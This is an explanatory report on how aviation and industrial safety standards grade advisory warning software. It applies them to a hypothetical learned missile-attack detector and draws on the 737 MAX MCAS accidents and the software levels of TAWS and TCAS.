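# Assigning criticality levels to warning software that only advises a human crew

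## What are criticality levels, and why is an advisory warning hard to place?

A criticality level is a grade that engineers give to a function, often one that software performs, according to how much harm its failure could do. The grade determines how much effort must go into specifying, building and checking that function. Flight-control software on an airliner, for example, needs far more effort than the software that plays seat-back films. Published standards set the effort required at each level in aviation, the process industries, nuclear power and the US military.

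These schemes work best for machines that act, such as a brake or a shutdown valve. An advisory warning function detects a danger and tells people about it but takes no action. Its failure can cause harm only through what people do or fail to do in response, and they may or may not catch the fault. A hard case is a learned detector that reports possible missile attacks to a military crew. Its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. People make every decision after the report, including whether to launch nuclear weapons in reply.

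### Aviation grades by the worst effect

Grading in civil aviation starts from the failure condition, which is the effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failure conditions into five classes of severity, and more severe conditions must be rarer. The ranges below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B for large airplanes. They are averages per flight hour, calculated by dividing the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the life of every airplane of the type by the total hours those airplanes will fly.

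The letters in the last column are design assurance levels (DALs). Levels A to D follow the row for primary systems of commuter aircraft in the FAA's guidance for small airplanes, *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011).

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed frequency | Average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement | E |
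| Minor | Slight increase in crew workload | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less, above 10⁻⁵ | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less, above 10⁻⁷ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less, above 10⁻⁹ | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

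A rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is one occurrence in a billion flight hours. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition.

Figures of this sort are based on accident records. For light single-engine airplanes, the FAA started from about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in poor visibility, attributed a tenth of those accidents to the airplane's systems, and divided the resulting rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour equally among ten failure conditions that could be catastrophic, which gave each 10⁻⁶. A catastrophic condition requires only level C in such an airplane but level A in a commuter aircraft, so even within aviation the word "catastrophic" does not determine the level by itself. Nobody could use this method for nuclear attack warning, because there is no record of mistaken launches to start from.

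A DAL governs the development process. The FAA reasons that complex systems can have too many states to test them all, so developers should work with a rigour that matches the severity of a malfunction. The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, and *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) traces its levels to the worst possible effect that anomalous software behaviour could have on an aircraft. Level A has the most rigorous objectives and level E has none. Tests at level C must run every statement in the code at least once, and tests at level A must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. These measures suit written rules, but a neural network runs nearly the same few lines of arithmetic on every input, so a single test image can cover most of the code and reveal almost nothing about what the network has learned.

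### Industry adds a number

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. Its publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission, explains it in a basic guide (IEC, 2004) using the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When a worker lifts the cover by 5 millimetres, a switch cuts the motor and applies a brake, and the blade has to stop within one second. This is the safety function. Engineers separately decide how certain it must be, based on the severity of the possible injury and how often someone lifts the cover. They express the answer as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding, and the blade's safety function gets SIL 2.

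Each SIL has two numerical bands, one for functions that seldom have to act and one for functions in frequent or constant use. The first band limits the probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that a protective measure fails when someone needs it. The second limits dangerous failures per hour. HSE, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, counts a function as seldom used if it has to act no more than once a year. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces both bands from the standard, along with the number of consecutive failure-free demands that would support each level.

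| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ≥ 10⁻⁵ to < 10⁻⁴ | ≥ 10⁻⁹ to < 10⁻⁸ | 460,000 |
| 3 | ≥ 10⁻⁴ to < 10⁻³ | ≥ 10⁻⁸ to < 10⁻⁷ | 46,000 |
| 2 | ≥ 10⁻³ to < 10⁻² | ≥ 10⁻⁷ to < 10⁻⁶ | 4,600 |
| 1 | ≥ 10⁻² to < 10⁻¹ | ≥ 10⁻⁶ to < 10⁻⁵ | 460 |

The last column follows from probability. If a function fails on a fraction *p* of demands, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 1% when *n* is about 4.6/*p*. For *p* = 0.01, the strict end of SIL 1, *n* is about 460.

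Unlike a SIL, which comes with a numerical target as well as requirements on development, a DAL has no numerical target. Daniels and Tudor quote DO-178C's explicit warning that development to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". The 10⁻⁹ in the aviation table limits the failure condition as a whole. Level A sets how rigorous the work must be on software that could contribute to that condition, and nobody has measured the software itself at 10⁻⁹.

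This difference comes from a disagreement about what a software failure is. Daniels and Tudor side with aviation. They argue that software repeats its mistakes exactly, and that a program with a 16-bit counter can run correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run. Ladkin and Littlewood, whom they criticise, accept that software repeats its mistakes but treat failure as random because nobody knows when the input that triggers it will arrive. A learned detector fits this statistical view better than most software does, since its developers routinely measure error rates on test data. But those rates hold only while the detector works under the test conditions, which is one of the limitations Daniels and Tudor list. Such conditions look very hard to guarantee for attack warning.

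Voting on the first part of the third edition of IEC 61508 ended on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new scope includes a clarification on artificial intelligence and human factors, but the related requirements cover only the hazard and risk analysis and refer to outside guidance. Engineers will probably still have to justify the criticality level of a learned detector case by case.

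### The missile-warning chain

In the American system, infrared satellites provide the earliest sign of an attack by detecting the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported in October that the Space Force had retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites while it prepares to field a new warning architecture. Ground radars detect the missiles some minutes later, once the missiles climb above the horizon. Radars detect reflected radio waves, so a glint of sunlight that triggers an infrared sensor does not register on them.

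Computers turn the raw signals into tracks, with launch points and likely targets. A warning crew then checks whether the sensors are working, whether a second kind of sensor agrees, and whether an attack makes any sense at that moment. Judging whether a missile attack is under way is called attack assessment. If the crew cannot rule an attack out, senior commanders join a conference call, form their own assessment and may bring in the president. Lin notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that in every known nuclear-armed state, the decision to use the weapons belongs to the national leader or leaders. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, and a missile from a nearby submarine flies for much less, so each stage gets a few minutes at most.

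A learned detector could sit at several points in this chain, and its position affects how well the crew can check its output. A detector that processed one satellite's data would pick out the hot spots that look like rockets, and the crew could still compare its report with the radars. A detector further along could merge the data from all the sensors into one assessment, which would leave the crew little independent evidence to check it against.

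Lin (2025) found no public knowledge of how any particular nation uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control. He lists integrating sensor data among the possible uses, but warns that an AI integrating all early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the training tape that ran on a live US computer in 1979 for a real attack. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was seeking AI to reduce confusion in missile defence. Missile defence is related to nuclear warning but separate from it, so the report is not evidence that a learned detector feeds the nuclear warning chain today.

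US policy seems to permit a detector that advises a human crew. In a 2022 statement quoted by Lin, the United States promised to keep a human involved in every step critical to a president's decision on nuclear use, including the steps that supply the information for it. A detector that advises a crew fits that wording regardless of how accurate it is.

Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early warning could recognise patterns faster than people do and leave leaders more time to decide, but also warns of false positives and a shortage of training data. Little data from nuclear crises exists, so a model trained on other crises is more likely to miss or misread the signals of a nuclear one. Peacetime tests would then measure the error rate under conditions that no longer hold in a crisis, when the detector's output matters most.

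### Two defensible grades for one detector

A false alarm of missile attack could contribute to a mistaken nuclear launch, and a missed detection could leave a real attack unseen. Both outcomes are far worse than the loss of one airplane. If the worst outcome sets the level, as it does for airborne software, the detector belongs at level A or SIL 4.

On its own, the detector only puts a message on a screen. The FAA's classes are for cockpits, but suppose they applied in a warning centre. A failure condition is minor, which means level D, if it involves only crew actions "well within their capabilities". For an experienced crew, dismissing a false alarm after one look at the radar data is arguably such an action. But a condition is hazardous, which means level B, if the workload is so heavy that nobody can rely on the crew to work accurately. A false alarm could also fit that description when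 the crew has only ten minutes to respond. The same software could therefore be level D or level B, depending on what is assumed about the crew.

Calling the detector "advisory" does not exempt it from the standards, either. IEC's examples of safety-related systems include a decision-support tool whose erroneous results affect safety, and IEC counts a human operator's critical actions as part of the system.

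So the criticality level depends on human mitigation credit, which is the reduction in severity, required reliability or level that engineers may claim because they expect a person to catch or correct the fault. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten, or perhaps one in a hundred with exceptional care.

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector raises one false alarm a year. Over 8,760 hours, that is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than ten times too high even for SIL 1. If the crew fails to catch one false alarm in ten, the rate falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, still just outside SIL 1. If it misses only one in a hundred, the rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which meets SIL 1 but is still more than a hundred times too high for SIL 4. These crew error rates come from HSE figures for operators responding to a real demand in a plant, and it is generous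 to apply them to crews who must recognise that there is no demand.

The multiplication also assumes that the crew's errors are independent of the detector's. Under its equipment rules, the FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless engineers can show that they are independent. That definition doesn't cover crew errors, but the same reasoning applies. A crew that gets most of its picture of the sky from the detector is considerably more likely to err when the detector has failed. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, adds to this dependence. Even for pilots, the FAA grants credit for crew action only after designers verify that the crew will recognise the fault and can act in time.

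### A detector with no safe state

Many protective systems can go to a safe state when something fails. For example, designers can arrange the interlock on a powered blade so that a broken wire stops the motor, and a stopped blade hurts nobody. HSE describes safety functions partly as functions that achieve or maintain a safe state, and in some plants the operators reach one just by removing power. An unnecessary stop loses some production.

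A missile-warning detector has no output that is safe in every situation. If its designers make it sound the alarm when its result is uncertain, its faults become false alarms, and if they make it stay silent, its faults become missed detections. Switching it off means it misses every missile. Developers can move the threshold at which a signal counts as a missile, but for a given detector, reducing one type of error generally increases the other.

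The two errors need targets on different scales. A missed detection can happen only during an attack, so its target is a probability of failure on demand (PFD). A false alarm can happen at any time, without an attack, so its target is a limit per hour. Routine operation shows how often the detector raises false alarms in peacetime. Evidence on missed detections is harder to get, because showing that the detector meets just the strict end of SIL 1 would take 460 attacks without a miss, and only test launches and simulations can substitute for those attacks.

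The crew is also less able to catch a missed detection than a false alarm. An alarm gives the crew something to check, but when the detector misses an attack, the screen looks the same as when there is none. The crew will notice the miss only if another sensor reports the attack separately. If the detector merges the data from all the sensors before anyone sees it, the human mitigation credit for missed detections may be close to zero, however much credit the crew deserves for false alarms.

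## When may an aircraft designer count on the crew to deal with a fault?

Aviation engineers give the crew credit for dealing with a fault when they decide how severe the fault would be. They begin with a functional hazard assessment, a systematic review of everything the airplane and its systems do. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly, and they put each resulting failure condition into one of the five severity classes. The FAA wants this done early in the design, and wants the result to set each function's design assurance level (DAL). The severity class also determines the depth of the later safety analysis.

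The expected crew response is part of that rating. The FAA tells engineers to consider whatever might alleviate or intensify the effects of a failure. Alleviating factors include the crew's ability to recognise the condition and act on it, and a separate system that still does a similar job. Intensifying factors include bad weather and anything else that makes the fault harder for the crew to handle.

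Some faults would make the airplane fly into the ground if nobody intervened. If the engineers assume no crew response, such a fault is catastrophic, which for a commuter aircraft means level A. If they expect the pilots to notice and correct it, with a significant increase in workload, it is major, which means level C. The lower level reflects only this assumption about the pilots, not a rarer fault or better software.

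### What the designer has to verify

When a safety case depends on the crew taking action, the FAA requires the designer to verify that the system provides the indication the crew is meant to respond to, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to complete the action successfully and in time.

The check on the indication requires sensors and logic good enough to "always detect" the situation, whatever its cause and whatever the phase of flight, operating conditions or environment. During this check, engineers may assume that the indicator itself works, because they assess its reliability separately. If a failure would be catastrophic when the crew doesn't know about it, the combination of that failure and the loss of its warning must be extremely improbable.

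Recognition and response depend much more on judgement. The FAA expects designers to consult engineers, pilots and human factors specialists, and to consider service experience and what would happen if the crew did the wrong thing or nothing. Complex situations may need simulator or flight tests. The crew's response can't require exceptional skill or strength, or interfere with their other safety tasks. A warning that calls for immediate action must come while the airplane and its crew can still prevent the catastrophe.

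If the necessary action fails these checks, the designer has to change the task or the system. If it passes, the designer still has to work out what would happen if the crew acted late or not at all. A severe result may count as an "unsafe system operating condition", which adds requirements for the warning and for the evaluation of the crew's response. The FAA does not say that such a result prevents the designer from counting on the crew.

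The FAA also says that crew action may alleviate a failure condition, but that designers should not use it in place of sound system design. Crew procedures are one of eleven fail-safe techniques in the circular, and the FAA says that any one of them is seldom adequate alone. For highly integrated systems, it asks designers to consider the effects of "overreliance" on crew and maintenance actions. It gives no measure of how much reliance is too much, so the designer and the certification office must judge.

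### Full credit or none

The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. If the crew can recognise the indications and the required actions don't cause excessive workload, engineers may treat those actions as "satisfactorily accomplished" in both quantitative and qualitative analyses. In a calculation, this means assuming that the crew always succeeds. If either condition isn't met, engineers can't take credit for the crew's actions, and the method doesn't allow partial credit for a crew that usually succeeds.

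Full credit still implies a level of human reliability, which can be roughly estimated from the FAA's own figures. Suppose a fault is catastrophic if the crew mishandles it, but engineers move it to a milder class because they expect the crew to cope. The fault may then occur as often as that class allows. For the catastrophic outcome to stay at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the crew can mishandle only a small share of these faults.

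| Class after crew credit | Highest allowed rate of the fault, per flight hour | Largest share the crew can mishandle |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 100 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 10,000 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE ordinarily assumes that a plant operator fails once in ten demands. If a flight crew failed that often, a fault occurring at the upper limit for a major condition would lead to catastrophe at 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, a thousand times the permitted rate.

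This is a worst case, since many faults are much rarer than their class allows and pilots drill some responses until they are nearly automatic. There is also a decent argument for leaving the number out, because an invented probability can look like evidence, and a designer under pressure could choose whichever figure makes the design pass. With a yes-or-no question, somebody at least has to defend the claim that the crew will cope. But if the answer is wrong, the calculation has no margin for the error, because engineers may already have used the milder class to justify a simpler design.

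### How the assumption failed on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a flight-control function that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It did this when a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. The airplane had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

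The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined Boeing's safety assessment in report ASR-19-01, published in September 2019. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in the normal flight envelope as major. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, pull against it with the control column and immediately trim away the extra force by moving the stabiliser back with a switch on the column. Boeing also assumed that, if this was not enough, they would carry out the runaway stabiliser procedure from memory, which includes cutting power to the trim motor. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed a response within four seconds. It also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

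The major rating also affected the hardware. Safety rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic condition, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design in which one bad sensor could set off MCAS. That rule does not cover major conditions. The assumption that pilots would deal with a fault therefore helped to justify using a single sensor, which made it more likely that they would have to deal with one.

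According to the NTSB, Boeing's engineers tested the pilot response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would and watching what the pilots did. The pilots felt the control forces change and could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping. But the engineers did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause this movement, so none of the false reading's other effects appeared in the cockpit.

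On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at about liftoff and kept going. Alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS, which the pilots' manuals did not describe, began pushing the nose down. The pilots trimmed it back up more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

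A different crew had flown the same airplane with the same fault the day before. They also struggled to understand it, but eventually cut power to the trim motor and reached their destination. The outcome thus depended on which crew was on board, and a rating system that gives the crew either full credit or none cannot reflect that.

Before the second accident, on 10 March 2019, Boeing had told operators about the danger and pointed pilots to the runaway stabiliser procedure. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also had a false reading and a stick shaker soon after takeoff. They cut power to the trim motor, but they were flying too fast to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They apparently restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. The crew had recognised the problem and taken the main step that Boeing expected, but that step did not meet the remaining condition,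 a reasonable expectation of success in the time available.

The NTSB concluded that the pilots on these three flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and that Boeing had not evaluated how the many alerts and indications would affect them. It recommended that safety assessments consider every alert a fault could produce, and that the FAA develop better ways to validate assumptions about pilots.

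The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Without that evaluation, the people reviewing one part of the design had little chance of noticing that its safety depended on an assumption made in another part.

The FAA's current guidance lists the failure of a sensor that feeds several systems as a possible common cause of multiple failures. On the MAX, the sensor that set off MCAS also set off the alarms that made MCAS harder to recognise. Because the fault and the crew's difficulty in catching it had the same cause, multiplying a sensor failure rate by an ordinary rate of pilot error would have greatly underestimated the chance of both happening together.

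### Changes since the accidents

When Boeing certified the MAX, the FAA's circular on system safety dated from 1988. Congress passed an aircraft certification law in 2020, and the FAA issued the present version of the circular in August 2024, along with changes to several system safety rules. The FAA says the new version follows Congress's instruction to emphasise clear documentation of certain technical details, failure modes and pilot response times. The airworthiness rule now requires systems to give crews the information they need to correct an unsafe condition in time, and requires designs to minimise errors that could create additional hazards. The circular is non-binding guidance, and it keeps the all-or-nothing treatment of crew action.

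European regulators concentrated on the evidence for assumptions about the crew. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had already acknowledged in its guidance on cockpit equipment that designs known to contribute to crew error had been accepted in the past because training or procedures were supposed to make up for them. After the MAX accidents, it drafted a certification memorandum on crew assumptions in functional hazard assessments. FlightGlobal reported that EASA had observed most applicants doing nothing systematic to show that their assumptions were valid. The draft called for at least a structured, documented process with traceable evidence. It focused mainly on cases in which crew behaviour affects the severity class, and it covered how pilots recognise, diagnose and respond to a failure.

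EASA published *Flight Crew Human Factors Assumptions in Aircraft and System Safety Assessments* (CM-SA-002, Issue 2) on 10 May 2023, according to its *Certification Memoranda Overview* (2024). EASA still listed the memorandum as final in December 2025. The memorandum sets criteria for how closely engineers must examine an assumption, according to a summary by the International Federation of Airworthiness, an industry body.

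A wrong assumption can also emerge after an airplane enters service. EASA's *Final Certification Memorandum CM-21.A-A-003*, published in August 2024, gives manufacturers guidance on analysing reports of incidents that involved human actions and deciding whether they reveal an unsafe condition. EASA also reminded airlines that they must send such reports to the manufacturers. This process should catch incidents like the one on the Lion Air airplane's previous flight, although the manufacturer would have needed the reports very quickly because the two flights were only a day apart.

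The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) published a more detailed procedure for analysing crew error in *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024). GAMA's Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group had recommended in 2023 that industry create such a method, one of 15 recommendations it drew from published reports on the MAX.

The analysts list the pilots' tasks and the ways each could go wrong. A pilot might skip a step, do it too late, turn a knob in the wrong direction or misread a display. For each error, the analysts describe the whole sequence of events twice, first with no safeguard to prevent or correct the error and then with the safeguards in place. They rate both versions on the FAA's severity scale.

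Suppose a pilot enters the wrong heading after takeoff. Without safeguards, the error could cause a mid-air collision, which is catastrophic, but with a collision-avoidance system and a second pilot who checks the entry, it might lead to a corrected course and some extra workload. The difference between the two severity ratings shows how much depends on the safeguards, and GAMA recommends giving more attention to those that turn a catastrophic outcome into a major one. The analysts have to show that a safeguard will be available, that someone can and will use it in time, and how it leads to the milder outcome. A cover over a switch doesn't lower the severity rating, because it makes an error less likely but not less harmful.

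GAMA recommends accepting a final severity rating of major or less for crew errors in normal conditions. It gives no such limit for errors made while the crew is already responding to a failure, because the failure itself sets a minimum severity. Like the FAA, it tells analysts to assume that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of a crew error.

GAMA's pair of ratings would also suit a functional hazard assessment, even though that assessment begins with a system fault and GAMA's method begins with a pilot's mistake. For MCAS, the ratings would have been catastrophic without pilot intervention and major with it, which would have shown that the pilots' response accounted for the whole difference.

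The method has gaps, though. GAMA recommends looking at one crew error at a time, but real emergencies tend to produce several. It also says that analysts may not need the first rating when a flight deck already exists and the manufacturer has established that its safeguards work. The MAX was a new version of an old airplane, and Boeing expected its pilots to handle an MCAS fault with an old procedure. A manufacturer in that position could have argued that the crew's task had not changed. GAMA does say that new procedures or other changes in how the crew interacts with the flight deck may call for an analysis, but that depends on somebody recognising the change.

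EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, set June 2026 as the target date for a report on human considerations in functional hazard assessments. GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (December 2025) gives guidance on which pilots should take part in human factors tests.

### A plausible message with no failure light

The FAA's conditions are for pilots, but they are a useful test for a missile-warning crew. Suppose a learned detector reports a launch that has not happened. The report looks like any other, and the detector may well give it a high confidence score. No component has broken, so no fault monitor is triggered, and the crew has to discover the error without any sign of a failure.

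The first condition, that the system provides an indication, is therefore the hardest to meet. The crew cannot tell from a false message alone that it is false. If the detector works only on satellite data, the crew can still check its report against the radars, but an empty radar screen is little evidence of a false alarm until real missiles would have climbed into view. This check comes several minutes late and works only for the directions the radars cover, so it falls well short of "always detect".

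A detector that merges the data may remove even this late indication. Designers could restore it by also sending the crew the raw radar picture. The FAA asks for this kind of system change when a crew can't do what the safety case requires.

Designers could test recognition, but they would need to avoid Boeing's shortcut and feed false data into the sensors, so that every display and alarm affected by the error responds as it would in a real event. A wrong message on an otherwise normal screen would make the test too easy. Even a realistic test has limits. GAMA points out that rare errors may never show up in a test, and that a test aimed at one particular error can prime the participants to expect it. A crew that knows it is in an exercise is presumably also more willing to call an alarm false.

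The action itself seems the easiest condition to meet. Dismissing an alarm takes no strength and little manual skill, and a crew can do it in seconds once it decides to. But a warning crew that dismisses a real attack by mistake may deprive its leaders of most of their time to respond, whereas a pilot who cuts power to the trim motor by mistake can usually still trim by hand. Training crews to dismiss alarms faster could help them reject more false alarms in time, but it could also lead them to dismiss more real attacks. The crew needs to know whether the alarm is true before it acts, and it has no indication of that.

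A missed detection gives the crew no message to question. Unless radar data reach the crew separately, such a fault cannot meet any of the FAA's conditions for relying on the crew.

The FAA wants credit for crew action to be consistent with relevant service experience. Airliners generate a great deal of that experience, but attack warning has had only a few serious false alarms, none of them from a learned detector. When engineers cannot validate an assumption that is critical to the result, the FAA tells them to build extra conservatism into the analysis or the design. A designer who could show the crew an independent radar picture in time might still argue for partial credit on false alarms, although the FAA's method has no way to grant it. For a detector that merges all its inputs before the crew sees them, the conservative choice is to rate a false alarm as though the crew will believe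 it.

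## What levels do cockpit warnings receive when the pilot makes the decision?

Airliners carry one system that warns of terrain and another that warns of a possible collision with another aircraft. Both leave the flying to the pilots. Regulators require the software to meet at least Level C for the terrain system and Level B for the collision system. Both levels are stricter than Level D, which would be enough if leaving the decision to the pilot made a faulty warning a minor matter.

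### Terrain warnings

A terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) compares an airplane's position and height with a stored map of the ground and sounds an alarm if the airplane gets too close, to stop crews from unknowingly flying a working airplane into a hillside. The FAA sets the minimum standard for this equipment in *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS)* (2017). It rates three kinds of computer fault as major: a false terrain warning, a loss of the function that the crew isn't told about, and misleading information. Developers must write the software to at least Level C, the level that matches a major rating. EASA uses the same ratings and defines misleading information as an incorrect picture of the terrain threat during an alert.

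Both regulators rate a loss of the warning function as minor if the crew knows about it. The crew can then fall back on charts and minimum safe altitudes, but a crew that doesn't know about the loss will take silence to mean that the path is clear.

The major ratings apply to Class A and Class B equipment. For Class C, a simpler type mainly for small private airplanes, the FAA rates the same three faults as minor, so Level D is enough. The FAA gives no reason, but its general guidance also accepts lower levels for small airplanes, so the lower rating is more likely due to the airplane's size than to its pilot being better able to catch a fault.

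A crew may not be able to catch a position error by comparing a terrain warning with the navigation display, because EASA allows a TAWS to take its position from the same source as the airplane's main navigation system. The TAWS must stop using a source that reports itself invalid, but an undetected error would shift the warning and the display together, so the two would still agree.

### Collision advice

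The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS II) sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. TCAS then calculates when each aircraft will be closest. About 20 to 48 seconds before that point, it issues a traffic advisory, which helps the pilots look for the other aircraft. Pilots are not allowed to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. If the danger continues, TCAS issues a resolution advisory 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, with a spoken command such as "Climb, climb" and a vertical speed to fly.

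The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2017) describes TCAS II as a supplement to the pilot, who keeps primary responsibility for avoiding collisions. But the circular's model flight manual requires pilots to comply with a resolution advisory unless they consider it unsafe, or know what caused it and can keep clear of the other aircraft. The TCAS logic assumes that they begin the manoeuvre within about 5 seconds, or 2.5 seconds if the advisory changes.

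The FAA distinguishes three ways a resolution advisory can go wrong. A false advisory comes from a malfunction or from a track of an aircraft that isn't there. An incorrect advisory responds to a real threat but commands a manoeuvre that brings the two aircraft closer together. An advisory counts as missing if it comes late or not at all despite a real threat. The table compares these with the corresponding faults in terrain warnings. It gives the TCAS II limits first for the busy airspace around airports and then for en route flight.

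| Failure | TAWS, Class A or B | TCAS II | TCAS II limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert with no real danger | Major | Same limits, but no class given | 10⁻⁴ / 10⁻⁵ |
| Real danger, no alert and no sign of a fault | Major | Hazardous | 10⁻⁴ / 10⁻⁵ |
| Misleading terrain picture, or incorrect advisory | Major | Hazardous | 10⁻⁴ / 10⁻⁵, for hardware faults |
| Loss that the crew knows about | Minor | Minor | 10⁻³, for all failures to perform the function |
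| Minimum software level | C | B | |

For incorrect advisories, the FAA sets a numerical limit only on hardware faults. For software it requires Level B instead.

These limits are looser than the usual one for a hazardous condition, which is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. The FAA allows 10⁻⁵, a hundred times that rate, because it considers the failure partly mitigated by air traffic controllers, who also keep aircraft apart, and by pilots' duty to see and avoid each other. In its explanation, the FAA doesn't mention the even looser limit of 10⁻⁴ near airports.

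The two limits seem to come from the circular's assumptions about traffic. Designers may assume that another aircraft presents a potential threat once every 10 hours near airports and once every 200 hours en route. If every such encounter needed an advisory, the limits would allow TCAS to miss about one in 1,000 near airports and one in 500 en route. These are PFDs of 10⁻³ and 2 × 10⁻³, within the industrial SIL 2 band. The hourly limits work for TCAS because encounters are common enough for designers to estimate their rate, which is not true of missile attacks.

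The hundredfold allowance gives partial credit for human action, which the FAA's general method for crew responses does not. The credit is for controllers and pilots keeping aircraft apart on their own, mostly before TCAS issues an advisory, not for noticing that an advisory is wrong. In missile warning, the closest equivalent would be a second team working from separate radar data, rather than a crew reading the detector's message. The allowance changes only the numerical limit, so the failure is still classified as hazardous and the software still has to meet Level B.

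Earlier versions of the circular discussed only incorrect advisories, and some manufacturers and FAA engineers treated a missing advisory as a loss of function, which they rated minor. The FAA corrected this in 2017 by stating that a loss is minor only if the system announces it, and that an unannounced missing advisory is hazardous.

After a mid-air collision over Brazil in 2006, the FAA also tightened the requirements for alerting crews to a loss of TCAS. A business jet's transponder had stopped transmitting without its crew noticing, so neither aircraft's TCAS could warn of the other. The jet landed, but all 154 people on the airliner died.

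### Why does collision advice need the higher level?

Neither the TAWS standard nor the TCAS circular compares the two systems, so any explanation of the gap between their levels is partly inference. Short warning times may help to explain why neither system is at Level D, but they don't explain why one is higher than the other. TCAS allows about 5 seconds for the pilot's first response, which leaves almost no time to investigate, but a terrain warning can also come less than a minute before impact. The FAA doesn't cite response time as a reason for either rating.

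The pilot's duty to obey TCAS advisories explains more about the system's criticality level. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their advisories so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. The FAA warns that a pilot who departs from the advisory may cancel out the other pilot's compliance. The FAA's list of accidents that influenced TCAS includes the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which a controller told one crew to descend while its TCAS told it to climb. The crew descended while the other aircraft was following its own TCAS advisory to descend, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

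Strict obedience makes such conflicts less likely, but it also removes most of the pilot's opportunity to catch a wrong advisory. This suggests that the software must be more trustworthy when the procedure discourages pilots from questioning it. However, the FAA doesn't give this as its reason, and crews also train to respond immediately to a terrain warning when they can't see the ground, so the duty to obey is only part of the explanation.

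Confirmation from another source is the one consideration that the FAA does cite. It relaxed the numerical limits for TCAS because controllers and the view from the window also guard against a collision. If the FAA had also used these safeguards to set the class, they would have lowered it rather than raised it. The TAWS standard mentions no comparable safeguards, even though a crew can often check its height and position in other ways.

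The most important difference is probably the effect of obeying a wrong warning. A pilot who obeys a false terrain warning climbs, which adds workload and may create a traffic conflict but usually makes the airplane safer from terrain. A pilot who obeys an incorrect resolution advisory flies closer to another aircraft. The FAA's definition of an incorrect advisory includes this harm, although the FAA doesn't use it to explain the gap with TAWS.

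That explanation doesn't account for the rating for silence, though. A silent TAWS and a silent TCAS both leave the crew unaware of a danger that could kill everyone on board, yet the TAWS failure is rated major and the TCAS failure hazardous. The FAA reasons that a missing TCAS advisory is a failure to provide reliable collision avoidance, which its equipment standard already classes as hazardous. This leaves unexplained why the standard chose that rating. Perhaps terrain is easier to avoid because it doesn't move and is on the charts, or the two standards simply developed separately.

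The levels don't rank the dangers either. When several warnings occur together, the FAA gives priority to windshear (a sudden change in wind), then terrain, then traffic. During a windshear or terrain warning, TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories and resumes only 10 seconds after the warning ends. A false terrain warning from Level C software can therefore suppress a genuine advisory from Level B software. This should be rare, but someone assessing either system alone could easily overlook it.

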